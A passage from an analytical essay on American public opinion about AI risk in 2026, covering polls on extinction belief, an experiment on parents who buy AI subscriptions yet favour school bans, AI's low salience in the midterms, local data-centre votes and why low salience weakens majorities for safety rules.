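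No experiment on AI messages appears to have reported fatalism as an outcome. Johanna's Oxford dissertation came closest, because she asked readers whether regulation would work, the belief that matters most in the research on fear and efficacy. Adding the two questions about risk with and without rules would take a minute. A warning that raised only the estimate without rules would give people a reason to want rules, while one that raised both estimates equally would make the danger seem larger but the rules no more useful.

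### How much an answer to a pollster means

SmarterArticles argues that belief in extinction from AI mostly doesn't lead to action. People read the warnings of September 2026 and then, often within the hour, asked a chatbot to draft an email. To show the gap between belief and action, the essay cites a march of about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. But PauseAI and Pull the Plug held the march on 28 February, more than six months before the September warnings, and the polls in the essay are American, so the march is weak evidence of how Americans responded.

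The Argument's figures are better evidence for easy agreement, because a strong belief that AI is likely to cause extinction should affect which issues people vote on, and it seems to have had little effect. Some respondents probably call extinction likely to express a general dislike of AI. But if the answers meant nothing, they would not correlate with support for slowdowns and bans as strongly as they did in Bullock and colleagues' survey.

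Chatbot use is much weaker evidence of what people believe. An experiment with parents shows why someone might pay for a technology they would rather nobody had.

### Parents who buy AI and would ban it

*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) examines what parents of teenagers do when they are told that AI may harm learning. In the main experiment, 993 American parents read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while people are using it. A random 482 of them also read that high school students with access to GPT later scored nearly 20% worse on quantitative reasoning when they had to work without it.

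Each parent then named the most they would pay for their teenager to have three months of an unrestricted chatbot subscription, worth $60. They did this four times, supposing that 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers drew a random sum of money. Parents whose price was above it received the subscription, and the rest received the money. Parents therefore did best by answering honestly. If a parent valued the subscription at $25 but said $40, and the sum drawn was $35, she would get the subscription instead of $35 in cash.

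On average, parents who read the warning came to think that unrestricted AI harms students' skills, a shift of 0.43 standard deviations, while the others still thought it helps. The warning had no measurable effect on what parents would pay (p = 0.75). But 57% of those who read it would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the others, a difference of 13 points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 19).

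Other teenagers' use of AI did affect the price. Parents offered over 60% more, about $11, when 80% of teenagers used AI than when 20% did. Bursztyn and colleagues describe this as a rat race. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how a warning can raise support for a ban without stopping anyone from buying. Suppose a student gains 3 points by using AI when others don't, or by not being the only one without it, and that using it also does some long-term harm.

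| | Harm seems to be 1 point | Harm seems to be 2 points | Harm seems to be 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of letting your own child use AI, whatever others do | 3 − 1 = +2 | 3 − 2 = +1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Benefit to each child if nobody uses AI rather than everybody | +1 | +2 | +4 |

If everybody uses AI, they all suffer the harm without gaining an advantage. A warning that raises the perceived harm from 1 to 2 doubles the benefit of a ban, but each parent should still buy the subscription. Only a much more alarming warning would change that. In a later experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues gave parents stronger evidence, including a report's conclusion that the risks of AI in education may outweigh the benefits. The average price parents offered fell, but they still offered more when more teenagers used AI.

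The calculation is too simple in one respect, since it implies that the milder warning should have lowered the price a little. The gap between what parents would buy and what they would ban may also have another explanation. Parents named a price with real money at stake, but they risked no money by saying they would prefer a ban. Some may have given the answer that the warning seemed to invite.

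Other results suggest that parents had thought about the issue. In another experiment, 56% supported banning AI tools that solve maths problems for students, but only 39% supported banning a structured tutoring system. When the researchers asked parents why they allowed AI at home while favouring a ban at school, the most common reason, given by about 20%, was that children without it would fall behind. These parents thought it was pointless for one family to hold back but that a rule for everyone would help, which is nearly the opposite of fatalism.

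The gap between private use and public opinion should be even wider for extinction risk. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription loses a useful tool and barely reduces the danger, so it is consistent to use the chatbot daily, believe Jacob Coxon and want a law. But the experiment concerned schoolwork, and nobody has repeated it with a warning about losing control of AI.

### AI's place in the midterms

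Most people have limited attention for politics. Elke Weber, who worked on the replication of the 1978 hazard study, has written of a "finite pool of worry", in which a new worry crowds out an old one. When she and colleagues tested the idea during the Covid pandemic, people's attention to climate change fell but their worry about it didn't. Americans may similarly worry about AI while paying it little attention.

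The share of people who rank AI highly depends on how many issues they can name. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC in which 35% of 1,119 adults named AI among the most important issues for their vote. People could name many issues, and 85% named the economy. When people could name only the two biggest issues facing the country, AI got 4% in both Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) and Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026).

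In Puck's results, nine issues ranked above AI, led by the cost of living at 45%. The 22% who chose jobs and the economy may include people who fear that AI will take their job, so the 4% who chose AI probably understates how many had it in mind. This fits the Seismic Foundation's finding that messages about jobs were the most compelling, but it also means that a successful message about jobs might not show up as concern about AI.

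After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote. AI came last at 1%, according to Cygnal's chief executive, quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, about 4 in 10 voters chose the economy as the country's top issue, 3 in 10 chose democracy, and about 1 in 10 each chose immigration and health care (WGAU, *How America voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). That leaves roughly 1 in 10 for all other issues combined, so at most about that many could have chosen AI.

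None of these polls can show whether the September warnings made AI a higher priority, because pollsters asked different questions before and after them. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a spring survey, but had gained more importance than any other issue.

Whether people feel AI's effects in their own lives probably also matters, apart from how soon they expect powerful AI. In 2023 polling, many Americans already expected very powerful AI within a few years. But in an April 2026 Fox News poll of registered voters, 43% thought AI made no difference to their personal life, while only 21% thought it made none to job creation. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. The Argument's respondents opposed bans on automation in most industries, but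 made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already use AI most.

A pollster could test the effect of time directly by asking people when they expect a catastrophe and then how they rank AI among political issues. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans in April 2023 about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50, but didn't ask how they ranked AI.

### When voters have something to vote on

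Local votes on data centres are the best evidence that people will act when they have a way to. Opponents won 40 of the 41 votes, in the same election in which AI came last in Cygnal's list. People don't have to care more about AI than about groceries to vote on a ballot measure, because they can do it while voting on other things. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address."

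Some candidates offered a similar choice. In Ohio's Senate race, which the Democrat Sherrod Brown won, people who opposed data centres in their community voted for him, according to the exit poll published by CBS News (2026). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that such opposition helped shape key races. The Ohio result doesn't prove this, because Democrats were already more likely to dislike data centres, and many of Brown's voters would have chosen him anyway.

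Voters who want AI companies to test their models have a harder time finding a party that shares their view. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same *Newsweek* webinar that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI had done, but felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control. Many of these voters wanted the government to intervene, even though the feeling Mamo described sounds like resignation.

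The data centre votes are weaker evidence of support for safety rules than campaigners might hope. Opponents complained about electricity bills, land and water, which don't apply to a testing requirement, and a town that can block a data centre still has no power to inspect a model. No state has yet held a vote that would show whether people who rank AI tenth will turn out in large enough numbers to pass mandatory testing.

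### Why low salience weakens a majority

Legislators, not voters, decide most safety rules. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 80,000 favour mandatory testing and 10,000 oppose it. If 1% of supporters would switch their vote over the issue, a legislator who backs testing gains 800 votes. If 10% of opponents would switch, because they work in the industry or expect the rule to cost them money, she loses 1,000. She therefore loses 200 votes overall by backing a rule with 80% support. If the share of supporters who would switch rises to 2%, she gains 600 overall, although nobody has changed their mind about testing.

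Research on other issues supports the general pattern. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies with public opinion in each American state. Policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, and more often on issues that got more public attention. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) studied laws on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when the public paid little attention. Their advantage came from lobbying and from expertise that politicians and journalists lacked. AI companies also have a great deal of such expertise.

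Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) made a stronger claim after examining 1,779 proposed changes in American policy. They concluded that wealthy people and organised groups had substantial influence, while average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics reply that middle-income and wealthy Americans usually want the same things, so average citizens often get their way and it is hard to tell from the data whose opinion mattered.

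Few senior congressional staffers expect AI to be a top issue for voters. In Punchbowl News' spring survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of them put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, and 93% put inflation there. Staffers who expect voters to focus on other issues have little reason to warn their bosses against weakening an AI bill.

When few voters treat AI as a priority, organised groups gain influence, and those groups aren't always from industry. Few voters ranked AI highly when Republican governors got the result they wanted in the Senate on state AI laws, and safety groups now have their own money too. But a small, well-funded campaign for safety rules can lose its advantage as soon as the other side spends more, while public support is harder to overcome with money when people vote on the issue.

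Salience can also change suddenly. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't reveal how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way.
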